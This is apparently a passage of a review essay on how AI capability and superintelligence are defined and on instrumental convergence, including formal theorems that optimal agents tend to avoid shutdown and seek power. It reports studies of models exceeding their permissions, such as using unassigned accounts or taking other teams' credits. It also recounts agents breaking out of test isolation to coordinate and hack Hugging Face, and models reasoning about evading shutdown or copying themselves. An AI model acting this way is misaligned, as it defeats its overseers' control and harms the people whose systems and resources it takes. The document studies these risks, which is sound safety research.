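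No computer can run AIXI. To be sure it had the shortest program for an environment, AIXI would have to rule out every shorter one, but some programs run forever, and there is no general way to tell which ones. Even if the complexities were known, the calculation over all possible futures would be far too large to carry out. The score can't be computed exactly either. A program can only approach its true value in the limit, so Legg and Veness (2011) looked for a workable substitute in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. Genewein and colleagues note that approximations to AIXI improve with more computing power, but that simple versions need very rapidly growing amounts of it for steady gains.

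AIXI is also an odd model for an agent that improves itself. Because AIXI is not computable, it isn't part of any environment it can consider. It therefore cannot represent the option of upgrading its own processor or the danger that somebody will unplug it. Genewein and colleagues report that a recent extension of the theory addresses this problem.

The choice of reference machine is a more damaging problem. A program's length depends on the language it is written in, so a program for chess can be very short on a machine with chess built in. Suppose chess takes one bit on such a machine, the lever five and alternation seven. The specialist now scores 0.5 and the learner 0.035, so their ranking has reversed even though neither agent has changed. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that this could happen, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the reference machines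 were simple.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that for any computable policy, including "do nothing", some reference machine gives it almost the highest possible score. They also proved that an AIXI built around one machine can score almost as low as possible on another. Their simplest construction is an environment in which the first action leads either to full reward for ever or to none. If the reference machine gives this environment 99.9 per cent of the weight, every agent scores above 0.999 or below 0.001, depending only on its first action.

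A subtler construction makes AIXI dogmatic. It gives a high probability to an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows some fixed routine, but gives no further reward once the agent departs from it. AIXI therefore sticks to the routine as long as the rewards are reasonably good, and never discovers that departing from it would not have ended them. Requiring machines to be able to imitate an ordinary machine with a short program would not exclude this construction, because a machine that keeps AIXI on any routine with a value above 0.001 needs at most ten extra bits to imitate an ordinary one.

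Leike and Hutter call these contrived machines unnatural, and their proofs don't show that sensible machines would disagree about ordinary agents. However, nobody has found a principled way to say which machines are sensible, and requiring the machine to be close to a standard one still leaves the standard to be chosen. The score can explain why a simple learner is more general than Deep Blue, but it can't provide a threshold for superintelligence that everyone would have to accept.

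### Tasks that bring power

Carlsmith says that a system has "advanced capabilities" if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world when done very well. His examples are scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military or political strategy. This definition doesn't depend on a measure of general intelligence, so a system could meet it and still be very bad at other tasks, such as writing poetry. The system may consist of many smaller ones, but together they should be able to automate the tasks more or less fully.

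Carlsmith deliberately set a low bar to include any system whose attempts to gain power would be worth taking seriously, and he accepts that some systems above it would not be very threatening. He doubts that any threshold is both necessary and sufficient for danger. The bar also changes over time because it depends on which tasks bring power, and those change with technology and society. Skill at hacking brought no power in 1900, and it would bring less than it does now if all important software were provably secure.

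The forum post *Not all capabilities will be created equal* narrows the list of capabilities to strategy. It proposes watching for agents that are better than the best groups of humans at strategic action in the real world, which includes predicting people, building coalitions, and acquiring resources over several years. Other skills matter less because a good strategist can buy them, as when an agent that can't solve a Rubik's Cube pays someone who can.

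One commenter objected that people with AI advisers would also become better strategists, so the standard would keep rising and AI might never meet it, however powerful it became. The post's author agreed that the standard rises, but replied that most of the tools that help people would also be available to AI agents. Another commenter imagined an agent running on a laptop with hardly any money. The author answered that this agent doesn't qualify, because strategic action depends on circumstances. On this reading, the definition covers resources as well as competence, so an agent could become strategically superhuman without learning anything if someone gave it $10 billion.

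### Better than every mix of people

*Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) uses economics to compare AI with firms as well as individuals, since people rarely work alone. An AI that outperforms every individual may still do worse than a firm. In the paper's example, each coder scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and each writer scores 1 at coding and 9 at writing. The product needs both skills, so a firm's competence is the harmonic mean of its members' average skills, which is low if either skill is low. A coder or writer working alone has a competence of 1.8. A team with equal numbers of each averages 5 at both skills and has a competence of 5. An AI that scores 4 at both has a competence of 4, so it would outperform anyone working alone but not the team.

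Their general definition uses the convex hull of human skill profiles, which is the set of all average profiles that some mix of people could have. An AI is superintelligent if it dominates this whole set. This amounts to beating the best specialist at every skill, since an average can't exceed its largest member. Here, the AI would have to score above 9 at both coding and writing. This requirement brings back the composite person implied by Good's definition. It is also stricter than winning in the market. An AI that scored 6 at both skills would outproduce any equally large and well-coordinated human team, but it would not be superintelligent.

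Coordination counts as a separate ability, because it determines how large a firm can usefully grow. If *c* is the average coordination score of a firm's members, the best size in the example is

1.75 / (1 − *c*) − 1.

A firm with a score of 0.75 does best with six members, and one with 0.97 does best with about 57. Above 1 there is no best size, since every additional member makes the others more productive. In the example, a superintelligence must also score above 1. Copies of one AI might do so, since they could share everything they know without loss and need not compete over careers.

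Present systems seem to be well below it. Imas and colleagues cite research in which teams of language-model agents failed on 41 to 87 per cent of benchmark tasks, partly because they lost information when handing over work. They also cite an incident during cybersecurity tests in July 2026, when about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a shared store of software packages and set up a message board. About 700 of them then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Imas and colleagues treat this as a breakdown because the agents were not doing their assigned tasks, but it is also evidence that hundreds of agents can work together on a project nobody gave them.

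Superintelligence in this sense would not immediately make people useless. In the example, specialists in a small market keep their jobs even after AI surpasses them at everything, because running the AI costs money and the specialists accept wages low enough to compete with it. Imas and colleagues limit this result to AI just past the threshold and do not offer it as a forecast.

### A hypercapable world

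The engineer Eric Drexler doubts that the important change will be a superintelligent agent. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he describes AI as a resource that expands "implementation capacity", the ability to design, develop, produce, deploy and adapt complex systems at scale. A hypercapable world is one where this capacity has become vast. AI can suggest designs, speed up development, automate factories, make products easier to use and monitor how well they work. Faster progress at one stage helps the next, and people can use the added capacity to build still more, including better AI.

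Drexler calls intelligence a resource because of how companies build and use AI today. Animals learn and act throughout their lives, but developers usually train a model first and then run it without further changes. They copy it across many machines, combine it with other models and give it thousands of different jobs. This arrangement contains no obvious single creature that could be said to want anything. Evolution made survival a condition of everything else animals do, whereas developers select models for how well they perform tasks. Drexler accepts that a system persistently pursuing an unlimited goal would have reason to gather resources and preserve itself, but he denies that a highly capable system must pursue such a goal.

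A world could therefore become hypercapable without any agent becoming hypercapable. Suppose a city needs a flood barrier. Several AI systems propose designs, others look for flaws, and the council picks one. Automated factories make the parts, and separate systems supervise construction and check the results. The city gets its barrier in months rather than the decades it once took, although no system understands the whole project or pursues any goal beyond its own assignment. Drexler points out that human institutions have sent spacecraft to the Moon in much this way. He also claims that such bounded tasks give AI no reason to seek power, but that is a separate argument about constraints.

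If Drexler is right, capability could rise enormously without the thesis about advanced agents being true. But agents could still be dangerous in a hypercapable world. Drexler allows that someone may build a unified agent, and it would have far more to acquire than it would today. For example, an agent that had stolen some money could order complex systems that would now take a large company years to build.

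Drexler applies "hypercapable" to a world but doesn't define a hypercapable agent, and the term has no agreed meaning for agents. It could refer to an agent's extraordinary competence, its extraordinary resources, or both. For example, a system of modest competence that controls a thousand automated factories could be called hypercapable because of its resources, but not its competence.

### Objections to a single scale

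Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, deny that there is a single scale on which every mind can be placed, though talk of agents becoming "more capable" suggests one. They define intelligence much as Legg and Hutter did, as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in various environments. But they think there are far too many kinds of goal and environment to weigh against each other without being arbitrary. One formula might rate a system at 3.56, and an equally plausible formula might give a very different figure. The dependence of Legg and Hutter's measure on the choice of reference machine is a mathematical version of the same difficulty.

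Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI a "strange intelligence" because it combines superhuman and subhuman abilities in patterns not seen in people. An image classifier may be excellent overall and still confuse a strawberry with a toy poodle. They argue that such errors show little about a system's general intelligence, just as optical illusions show little about ours, and that high IQ test scores show equally little. They expect AI to keep some weaknesses relative to people for as long as its architecture differs from the brain's, so they think a machine that beats people at virtually everything is unlikely. The philosopher Susan Schneider's category of "hyperintelligence" fits their view better, since it includes systems that are brilliant at some things and poor at others. Her term is unrelated to Drexler's hypercapable world.

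The objection also affects the idea of an intelligence explosion, because intelligence can't be plotted against time without a single scale. Forecasters can instead track something narrower, such as the length of software tasks that a model can complete, which can grow exponentially. They then have to argue separately that growth in this measure brings growth in other abilities.

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) want to replace the goal of general intelligence with superhuman adaptable intelligence, which could learn to exceed people at anything important that people can do, and could also learn useful things that people can't. They would measure progress by how quickly it learns new tasks. They argue that even humans are specialists. Magnus Carlsen, they say, seems good at chess only because other people are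 so bad at it, and ordinary computers beat him easily. Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk have objected that the brain is general in the sense that it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that nobody has enough of these, so real people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

They also dismiss the Legg-Hutter definition as unachievable, since a system that divided finite energy among infinitely many tasks would have almost none for each. But the definition gives tasks unequal weights, which shrink so quickly that a finite system can earn most of the available score in the simpler environments and ignore nearly all the rest. Their own proposal also requires weighting tasks. A system may learn languages quickly and surgery slowly, so someone has to decide which tasks are important.

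Another objection is that a superintelligent machine would have faster processors, more memory and perfect copies of itself, but would still think in the same ways as people, because there is no higher kind of thinking to reach. This may be true, but speed alone could be a serious problem. Carlsmith notes that computer clocks run about ten million times as fast as neurons can fire. A machine that used even a small part of that advantage could leave people no time to respond, whether or not they could eventually have followed its reasoning.

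An agent can become more capable overall even if its abilities are uneven. Carlsmith observes that houses differ in many ways, but a mansion can still be better to live in than a shack. Genewein and colleagues similarly hold that the Legg-Hutter score could rise smoothly with more computing power, given ideal algorithms, while a real system's abilities stayed jagged. Suppose an agent scores 9 at coding, 2 at driving and 4 at persuasion, and later scores 12, 2 and 7. Its average has risen from 5 to 7, though its driving hasn't improved. Any weighting that counts coding or persuasion at all would also give it a higher overall score, because none of its individual scores fell.

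The weights matter when an agent improves in one ability but gets worse in another. If its persuasion had risen to 7 while its coding fell to 6, an equal weighting would show no change. Giving persuasion more weight would show a gain, and giving coding more weight would show a loss. There might then be no definite answer to whether the agent had become more capable overall. But the ability that worries someone concerned about manipulation would clearly have grown.

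## Why more capability helps with almost any goal

An agent can seek capability as an instrumental goal, without wanting it for its own sake. The LessWrong wiki's article on instrumental convergence compares this to air passengers, who buy tickets only because they want to get somewhere. Omohundro and Bostrom each listed things they expected to be useful in this way to nearly every advanced agent.

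### Two lists

Omohundro called the items on his list "drives", meaning tendencies that an advanced AI will have unless someone explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom kept the idea but disliked the word, because it suggests a psychological urge. Most people file their tax returns to avoid trouble that would interfere with their other plans, and nobody would call that a drive. Bostrom's list and the one in Omohundro's *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) match roughly as follows.

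| Omohundro | Bostrom |
|---|---|
| Self-protection, including protection of the agent's goals | Self-preservation; keeping its final goals intact |
| Self-improvement | Cognitive enhancement |
| Efficiency | Better technology |
| Resource acquisition | Resource acquisition |

The last three rows concern capability. Cognitive enhancement makes an agent more competent, and acquisition adds to its resources. Technology can do either, since a faster algorithm makes an agent more competent and a new factory is a resource. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) treats resources, information and cognitive enhancement as forms of power.

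In his instrumental convergence thesis, Bostrom argues that because some things would be useful for a wide range of goals and situations, many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Just before stating the thesis, he makes a stronger prediction about "almost any intelligent agent".

### Intelligence, technology and resources

The two authors disagree about how much an agent should improve its own thinking. Omohundro expected it to remove every irrationality it had the resources to fix. His example was someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and so drives in circles without ending up better off. In markets and natural selection, such mistakes are harmful only when a competitor exploits them, but a self-improving machine could look for weaknesses in itself that nobody had found yet.

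Bostrom saw less reason for an agent to make its beliefs fully consistent. A bookmaker can offer an agent with inconsistent beliefs a set of bets that each look good to it but together guarantee a loss. But an agent that never bets faces little risk of this, and it saves the effort of making its beliefs consistent. The same reasoning applies to knowledge. In the standard model, a piece of information is worth the expected value of the agent's best decision with it, minus the expected value of its best decision without it. This is never negative, but it is zero if the information would not change any decision. For example, a train timetable is worthless to someone who has already decided to drive. If learning takes time or storage, an agent may prefer to know less. Bostrom's example is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, then attaches itself permanently and digests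 part of its own brain.

He thought enhancement would be enormously valuable in one special case, where an agent has fairly unbounded goals and could become the first superintelligence. Greater intelligence might then let it shape the whole future according to its preferences.

Better technology, at its simplest, lets an agent get more of what it wants from the same inputs. Adopting it has drawbacks, including the effort of learning to use it and fitting it to everything already in place. It can also help some people and harm others. Mechanical looms made textile production more efficient but threatened to make handloom weavers' skills worthless, so the weavers who opposed them may have had good reason. Even an agent with no rivals might turn down a technology because it has no use for it or is too impatient to wait for the benefits. Bostrom also imagines a world government that avoids inventing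 tools that would help rebels.

Bostrom argues that a superintelligence could keep finding uses for more resources even if it didn't care about status, a common reason people accumulate wealth. It could use extra computers to think faster and for longer, and extra matter to build backups and defences. With mature technology, these resources might also take very little effort to acquire. A single self-reproducing space probe could begin to colonise a large part of the universe, so launching one would give the agent a growing supply. Even an agent that cared only about its home planet could use distant resources to protect it.

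An impatient agent would not necessarily stop this expansion later on. Today it may care very little about resources it would gain in 100 million years, but it would care equally little about the resources needed to launch another probe at that time, so a launch that is worthwhile now can still be worthwhile then.

The limits Bostrom placed on this argument matter more for agents in the near future. An agent that has no easy way to gather resources or make them useful may do better to use what it has directly on its goal. Rivals may also have already taken the resources within reach. Bostrom admitted that strategic reasoning is complicated and poorly understood for an agent that suspects it has powerful competitors. His most confident predictions are therefore about an agent that already has advanced technology and no serious opponents.

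### Whether to work or invest

A small model shows when gaining capability is worth the delay. An agent has *T* periods and starts with a capability of 1. In each period it can work, which produces an amount equal to its current capability, or invest, which produces nothing but raises its capability by a fraction *g*. Any investing should come first, because an improvement helps only with later work. If the agent invests for *k* periods and then works, its total output is

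(*T* − *k*)(1 + *g*)^*k*.

The table shows the results for ten periods and a gain of 50 per cent from each investment.

| Periods of investing | Capability afterwards | Total output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 13.5 |
| 3 | 3.4 | 23.6 |
| 5 | 7.6 | 38.0 |
| 7 | 17.1 | 51.3 |
| 8 | 25.6 | 51.3 |
| 9 | 38.4 | 38.4 |

The agent produces the most if it spends seven or eight of its ten periods improving at the job and the rest working. If it spends nine periods improving, it becomes more capable but produces less, because it has only one period left to work. With only two periods in total, the agent produces 2 if it works in both and 1.5 if it spends the first improving.

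In general, if *n* periods remain, investing in the next one pays when (1 + *g*)(*n* − 1) is greater than *n*, or equivalently when

*n* > 1 + 1/*g*.

With a gain of 50 per cent, the agent should invest if more than three periods remain. With a gain of 10 per cent, it should invest only if more than eleven remain, so an agent with ten periods left should work instead.

The calculation is the same whether the agent is proving theorems or making paperclips, so the argument covers many goals. The argument also doesn't require gains to compound. If each investment added 0.5 to capability instead of multiplying it by 1.5, the agent should still invest, in this case for four periods, and would produce 18 instead of the 10 it would get without investing.

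But the example assumes that the goal is open-ended, so that the fiftieth unit of output is worth as much as the first. If the agent needed only ten units and didn't mind when it finished, it would have no reason to invest. If it was in a hurry, it could invest for three periods and finish in six instead of ten. When the job is small, though, even an agent in a hurry has no reason to invest. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Improving its own mind first would only delay the delivery.

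The example also assumes a long horizon. Carlsmith thinks that many of the tasks people want AI to do are too short to reward acquiring resources on a large scale, and he sees no strong commercial case for agents that plan over unlimited time. He does expect demand for agents with somewhat longer horizons, such as those that help a company grow over five years or manage a retirement portfolio. An agent might also develop a long horizon by accident. For example, an agent trained to be harmless might come to care about preventing harm in the distant future.

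Investment also carries no risk in the example. If each attempt had a one-in-three chance of ending the agent's career with nothing produced, that risk would exactly cancel the 50 per cent gain, and the agent would still have lost the working time it spent on the attempt.

### From useful to pursued

Bostrom's step from usefulness to pursuit has drawn more criticism than his claim about usefulness. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that writers often run together:

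- **Goal Realization:** some things, such as power, would help agents achieve a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations.
- **Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue these things.
- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** they would be likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently and catastrophically lose power.

Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Omohundro's chess robot would rob the bank, because the money would buy chess books and tutors and its only goal is to win games. Omohundro thought the remedy was to build agents with cooperative goals and back these up with laws. He and Thorstad can therefore agree about whether a given agent would rob a bank, but they differ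 over how much of Thorstad's restraint an advanced AI is likely to have if nobody takes special care to build it in.

Gallow makes a similar distinction by pointing to ordinary costs. Trying to become a billionaire, for example, would take more time than the money is worth to him. Some people reply that a superintelligence could get wealth and technology at much lower cost. Gallow answers that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who assumes low costs is making an assumption about the agent's desires. This is only partly right, because in the work-or-invest example the cost of investing is the output the agent gives up, and an agent that learns faster recovers that output sooner whatever it is producing. Gallow's point is stronger for costs such as breaking a promise, which bother some agents but not others.

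*AI prediction case study 5* divides Omohundro's thesis in much the same way, into a weaker claim that an AI of a generic design could end up with these drives and a stronger claim that it very likely would. It finds strong evidence for the weaker claim.

### One open-ended goal

A powerful reply to the critics is that an agent will always have a use for more resources if even one of its goals can never be fully satisfied. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this case in *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligence. A diver whose equipment fails will fight to reach the air, but few divers keep a growing stockpile of oxygen at home, because their need for it is limited. The same diver would probably accept an easy chance to become much richer. Someone with both kinds of desire is insatiable overall,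 because they can put whatever is left after meeting the limited desires towards the unlimited one. The more goals an agent has, the more likely it is that at least one is unlimited. Even an agent that wanted only to paint a car red could keep checking the colour and building defences against anyone who might repaint it.

This is a good reply to the suggestion that a complicated agent would eventually have enough, but a weaker one to Thorstad, whose objection to robbing banks does not fade once his other needs are met. Suppose an agent values each extra dollar at 1 and counts any theft as a loss of 1,000. Its desire for money is open-ended, so it will keep earning honestly for as long as it can, but it won't steal $500. It would steal $1 million if it were sure of getting away with it, because an open-ended goal can outweigh any fixed scruple when the gain is large enough.

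Thorstad calls the catastrophic version of this "rapid swamping", in which an agent values some achievable amount of success more than it minds disempowering humanity. He accepts that AI systems will be misaligned to some degree. But an agent that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea is misaligned without threatening civilisation. He wants an argument that the flaws will be large enough to matter, and doubts that anyone has given one. He also argues that language models understand more than their literal instructions. As evidence, he told GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused. The refusal shows that the model could recognise a terrible plan when someone described it, but it is much weaker evidence about what an agent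 would do over months of unsupervised work, when the temptation is less obvious and the agent has something to gain.

### What current agents do

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten AI models on realistic jobs that they could finish properly or by a shortcut, which the rules usually forbade. In one job, the model had to submit a computing task before a deadline and could do so through a higher-priority account not assigned to it. In another, it had to keep a cloud service running on too small a budget and could take credits from another team without approval. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1 per cent), and two Gemini models accounted for about two-thirds of those cases.

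The rate rose by 15.7 percentage points when the researchers blocked the proper route, so that the agents could finish the job only by using the shortcut. Telling the agents that success was critical had no comparable effect. The agents therefore responded to how useful the shortcut was, as the thesis would predict. Yet in most runs they didn't use it even when they could not succeed without it, which fits Thorstad's point that an agent can recognize that something is useful and still not take it.

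If competence alone made agents pursue such goals, training that improved their reasoning might also increase this behaviour. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, found no steady increase in a small open model, OLMo-3-7B-Think. They gave 76 test scenarios to sixteen successive versions of it, and another model judged whether the answers showed reasoning aimed at goals such as evading shutdown or copying itself. The share of such answers was 25 per cent after the model had learned from example answers. It rose to 46 per cent early in reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for solutions a program could check, and fell to 12 per cent by the end. A second judge agreed with the first on only 55 per cent of answers at the peak, so the height of the peak is uncertain, but agreement was 88 per cent at the end. The scenarios tested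 only what the model wrote, and a model that writes about copying itself may never try to do it.

Both experiments mainly tested for behaviour that people would object to, but an agent can gain capability without such behaviour. In the job with the deadline, the proper route was to use the assigned account and officially request more computing time or higher priority. An agent that made such a request in every run would have been seeking resources each time, but Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues would have recorded no misconduct.

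The claim that advanced agents tend to gain capability is therefore much easier to defend than the claim that they tend towards catastrophe, because it needs Goal Pursuit but not Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. Thorstad says that most people sometimes pursue money and other forms of power, and that he hopes to receive his salary every month. An agent with his scruples would not rob a bank, but it could still take every promotion, learn every useful skill and save part of its pay. After twenty years, it could be far more capable than when it started.

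## What the theorems on power-seeking prove

Several researchers have tried to turn Bostrom's informal thesis into mathematics. They have proved that, in simple model worlds, agents with most possible goals will avoid shutdown, keep more outcomes within reach or collect spare resources. Critics mostly accept the proofs but doubt that they predict much about real agents, whose goals come from training rather than being drawn at random. The proofs are weaker support for the claim that advanced agents tend to gain capability over time, because an agent can keep its options open for a long time without becoming more capable.

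### Power as an average over goals

Most of the theorems use a Markov decision process, a standard model of an agent that acts step by step. The world is in one of a finite number of states, each with a numerical reward. In each state the agent picks an action, and the state and action together determine the probabilities of the next state. Later rewards are discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1, so a reward *t* steps away is multiplied by γ^*t*. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one. A policy specifies an action for every state, and an optimal policy earns the highest expected total of discounted reward.

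Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, used this model to define power. In their view a position is powerful if an agent there could do well at many different goals. They represent a goal by a reward function, which assigns a reward to every state. Let *R*(*s*) be the reward for state *s*, and let *V*(*s*) be the total that an optimal policy can expect when it starts there. Then

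Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)],

where E is the average over some probability distribution of reward functions. The subtraction removes the reward for being in *s* already, over which the agent has no control. The fraction in front turns the total into an average per step. Without it, power would grow without limit as the agent became more patient.

Suppose an agent at a junction can either shut down or continue to a second junction, where *n* doors lead to *n* other end states. Once it enters an end state, including shutdown, it stays there. Each state's reward is an independent random number, spread evenly between 0 and 1. After shutdown the agent has only one possible future, with an average reward of 1/2, so its power is 1/2. At the second junction it can pick the best of *n* end states, whose reward averages *n*/(*n* + 1). Its power there is 2/3 with two doors, 0.9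 with nine and 0.99 with ninety-nine. Power cannot exceed 1, so an agent with ninety-nine doors would gain only about 0.005 by finding another ninety-nine.

### Counting goals by permutation

The same example shows how often shutdown is the best choice. Suppose there are four end states, one of them shutdown, with rewards of 10, 7, 4 and 0. There are 24 ways to assign these rewards to the states, and shutdown gets the 10 in six of them. A very patient agent cares almost entirely about where it ends up, so it prefers shutdown in a quarter of these assignments. With *n* other end states, the share is 1/(*n* + 1), or 1 per cent when *n* is 99.

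Turner and colleagues generalise this count. The orbit of a reward function is the set of all reward functions made by rearranging its rewards among the states. They say a claim holds for "most" reward functions if, in every orbit, it is true of at least as many members as the opposite claim is. This is a weak requirement, since an even split can meet it.

The proof works by pairing goals. Suppose a step to the right leads to a region that contains a relabelled copy of everything on the left, and perhaps more. Whenever a reward function makes left the better choice, swapping the rewards of the left region with those of its copy makes right better. Each goal that favours left therefore has its own partner that favours right, so at least as many goals favour right as favour left. This holds for every discount factor, but real environments seldom contain such exact copies. For an agent that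 optimises only its long-run average reward, the proof requires less, because it compares only the places where the agent could settle. It implies that for most goals the agent will not settle in any one given state, such as shutdown. In the video game Pac-Man, death is such a state because it ends in a single frozen screen, while survival leads to thousands of other possibilities.

But an optimal agent does not always take the step that gives it the most power. In one of the paper's examples, a step north leaves three end states within reach, while a step north-east leaves only two of those three. With evenly spread rewards, the agent's power is 3/4 after going north and 2/3 after going north-east. Yet north-east is the optimal move two-thirds of the time, because the agent already knows which end state it wants, and north is a detour unless it wants the third.

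### Agents that are not optimal

Real agents rarely act optimally, so *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a weaker condition. It covers decision procedures with adjustable settings, such as the utility assigned to each outcome. A procedure is retargetable if, whenever its settings lead it to one kind of outcome, rearranging them would lead it to another kind. In the paper's version of Pac-Man, the player can die at once, reach a cherry or reach an apple. If death has a utility of 10, the cherry 5 and the apple 0, the player chooses death. Swapping death's utility with the cherry's makes the player choose the cherry, and swapping it with the apple's makes the player choose the apple. Each setting that leads to death therefore has two counterparts of its own that lead to survival, so at least twice as many settings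 lead to survival as to death. With *n* such counterparts for each fatal setting, the ratio is at least *n* to 1.

The condition covers some very simple procedures, such as picking one of the three outcomes at random. A player that does this survives two times in three, though it has no goal. The theorem doesn't apply to a player that chooses death under every setting, because that player is not retargetable.

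The result also depends on whether the procedure chooses among actions or final outcomes. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, the player's first move can be up, down, left, right or a jump. Suppose every move except down is fatal. A procedure that values moves for their own sake will choose a fatal one under most settings, because four of the five moves are fatal. A procedure that values final outcomes will usually choose down, because survival makes far more outcomes possible. Both procedures tend to choose from the larger set of options, but that leads to survival only when the options are outcomes.

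Turner and Tadepalli suspect that better training methods are more retargetable. DQN, an older algorithm, could not learn to leave the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, so changing the rewards outside that room would not have affected what it learned. Go-Explore, a later algorithm, explores well enough to finish the game, so changing the rewards could plausibly lead it almost anywhere. If this pattern holds for real-world tasks, agents will tend more strongly to seek power as they become more competent, though this would not show that seeking power makes them more competent.

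### Goals that fit the training

Developers do not choose goals at random, and training rules out many possible goals. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) therefore consider only the "training-compatible goal set", which contains every reward function for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. For example, in the training levels of a game called CoinRun, the coin was always at the end of the level, so the agent's behaviour fit both "reach the coin" and "reach the end". When experimenters put the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

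The counting argument also works when the agent is in a new situation from which it can't return to any state it saw in training. The rewards of the new states made no difference during training, so shuffling them gives another compatible goal. The agent therefore avoids shutdown for at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the compatible goals, where *n* is the number of states that it could reach and keep revisiting, and that carry enough weight at its discount factor.

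Patience matters in this model because shutdown gives a reward only once, while a state where the agent can stay gives one at every step. Such a state counts towards *n* if the agent can reach it within 22 steps when γ = 0.9, but it must be one step away when γ = 0.5. The proof also requires that no reward is negative. Otherwise, an agent might shut down because every other state it could reach had a negative reward.

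The most doubtful assumption is that training picks one of the compatible goals at random, with equal chances. The CoinRun agent kept a simple goal that had worked before, rather than ending up with an arbitrary preference among unfamiliar positions. A trained agent's attitude to shutdown may likewise depend on what it learned about similar situations. If so, we can infer little about that attitude from the number of alternatives. Krakovna and Kramar include the random choice of goal among the assumptions they would like future work to examine.

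### Resources in a divided world

Instead of counting goals, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, model a universe divided into regions. At each step the agent acts in every region, and its resources determine which actions it can take. Actions can use up resources or produce new ones. The agent cares only about the final state of the regions, and it always finds the best plan that its resources allow.

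Their central idea is a "cheap lunch", a plan that may need some resources to start but returns them all and produces extra. Suppose an agent wants to fill a city with towers and doesn't care what happens to a nearby desert. It has ten units of energy, and each tower uses one. Solar panels in the desert would tie up four units for a while, then return them and supply six more. The agent can build sixteen towers if it installs the panels first, but only ten if it leaves the desert alone.

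Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that adding a cheap lunch in a region the agent doesn't care about never makes its plan worse, if the rest of the plan can spare the resources. It improves the plan if the extra resources allow an action that the best plan needs. An agent that cares about the desert as it is may still leave it alone. In this model, the agent trades only as long as trade brings it more than taking the resources by force. Some earlier writers had argued that powerful AI would behave ethically because it would profit from trade.

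The conclusion follows almost directly from the assumptions, as Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge. The model assumes that more resources can only add to what the agent can do, and that the agent uses them perfectly. It is useful mainly because it shows exactly which assumptions an objector would have to change, for example by adding rivals who retaliate or uncertainty about whether the panels will work.

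### What random desires can show

Gallow grants for the sake of argument that an agent's desires are a random sample from all possible desires, and asks what it would then choose. Very little follows with certainty, because for any two acts whose expected consequences differ, infinitely many desires favour each act. He therefore looks for biases, and calls an act convergent if the agent would choose it from a menu of *n* acts with a probability above 1/*n*. On a menu of ten, a probability of 11 per cent would be enough, although the agent would choose something else 89 per cent of the time.

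Gallow finds a bias towards acts that leave less to chance. Suppose an agent can choose between two certain outcomes and a coin toss between two others, and its utility for each outcome is a random number between 0 and 1. The toss is the best choice in 7/24 of cases, or about 29 per cent, instead of the third that would be expected without a bias. The toss's value is the average of two random numbers, which tends to lie near the middle of the range, so it is less likely to be the highest of the three. Gallow also finds biases towards keeping present desires and towards acts that offer more choices later. But he finds no reason to think an agent is more likely than not to protect its survival, enhance its mind, develop technology or gather resources.

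Whether an agent is likely to enhance itself first depends on how one describes the decision. Suppose an agent can either act now, with one possible outcome, or improve its technology first and then choose among nine outcomes. Each of the ten plans is equally likely to be the best for an agent with random desires. Nine of them begin with the improvement, so the agent has a 90 per cent chance of starting with it, if it loses nothing by waiting. This is Gallow's bias towards later choices. He denies that it is a bias towards gaining power or resources, though he accepts that the two may overlap in particular decisions. He also points out that having more options is not always useful, since they take longer to consider and may provoke resentment and competition.

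The biases Gallow identifies can also conflict. For example, a risky research project might open up many new choices but leave a great deal to chance. In an online exchange, Gallow said he had no idea which bias would be stronger in a particular decision of this sort. He accepted that critics could reasonably object to how he assigned probabilities to desires, but wanted to know which distribution they would use instead.

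### Dreamland

Thorstad makes three objections to the theorem of Turner and colleagues. One is that the theorem is about avoiding shutdown, while the argument for catastrophe needs agents that try to disempower humanity. Turner and colleagues connect the two with an unproven conjecture that patient agents tend to gather resources at the expense of others. An agent could have a lot of power in their sense and use it to save whales. It also isn't obvious that disempowering people keeps an agent's options open, since the agent would then have fewer others to deal with.

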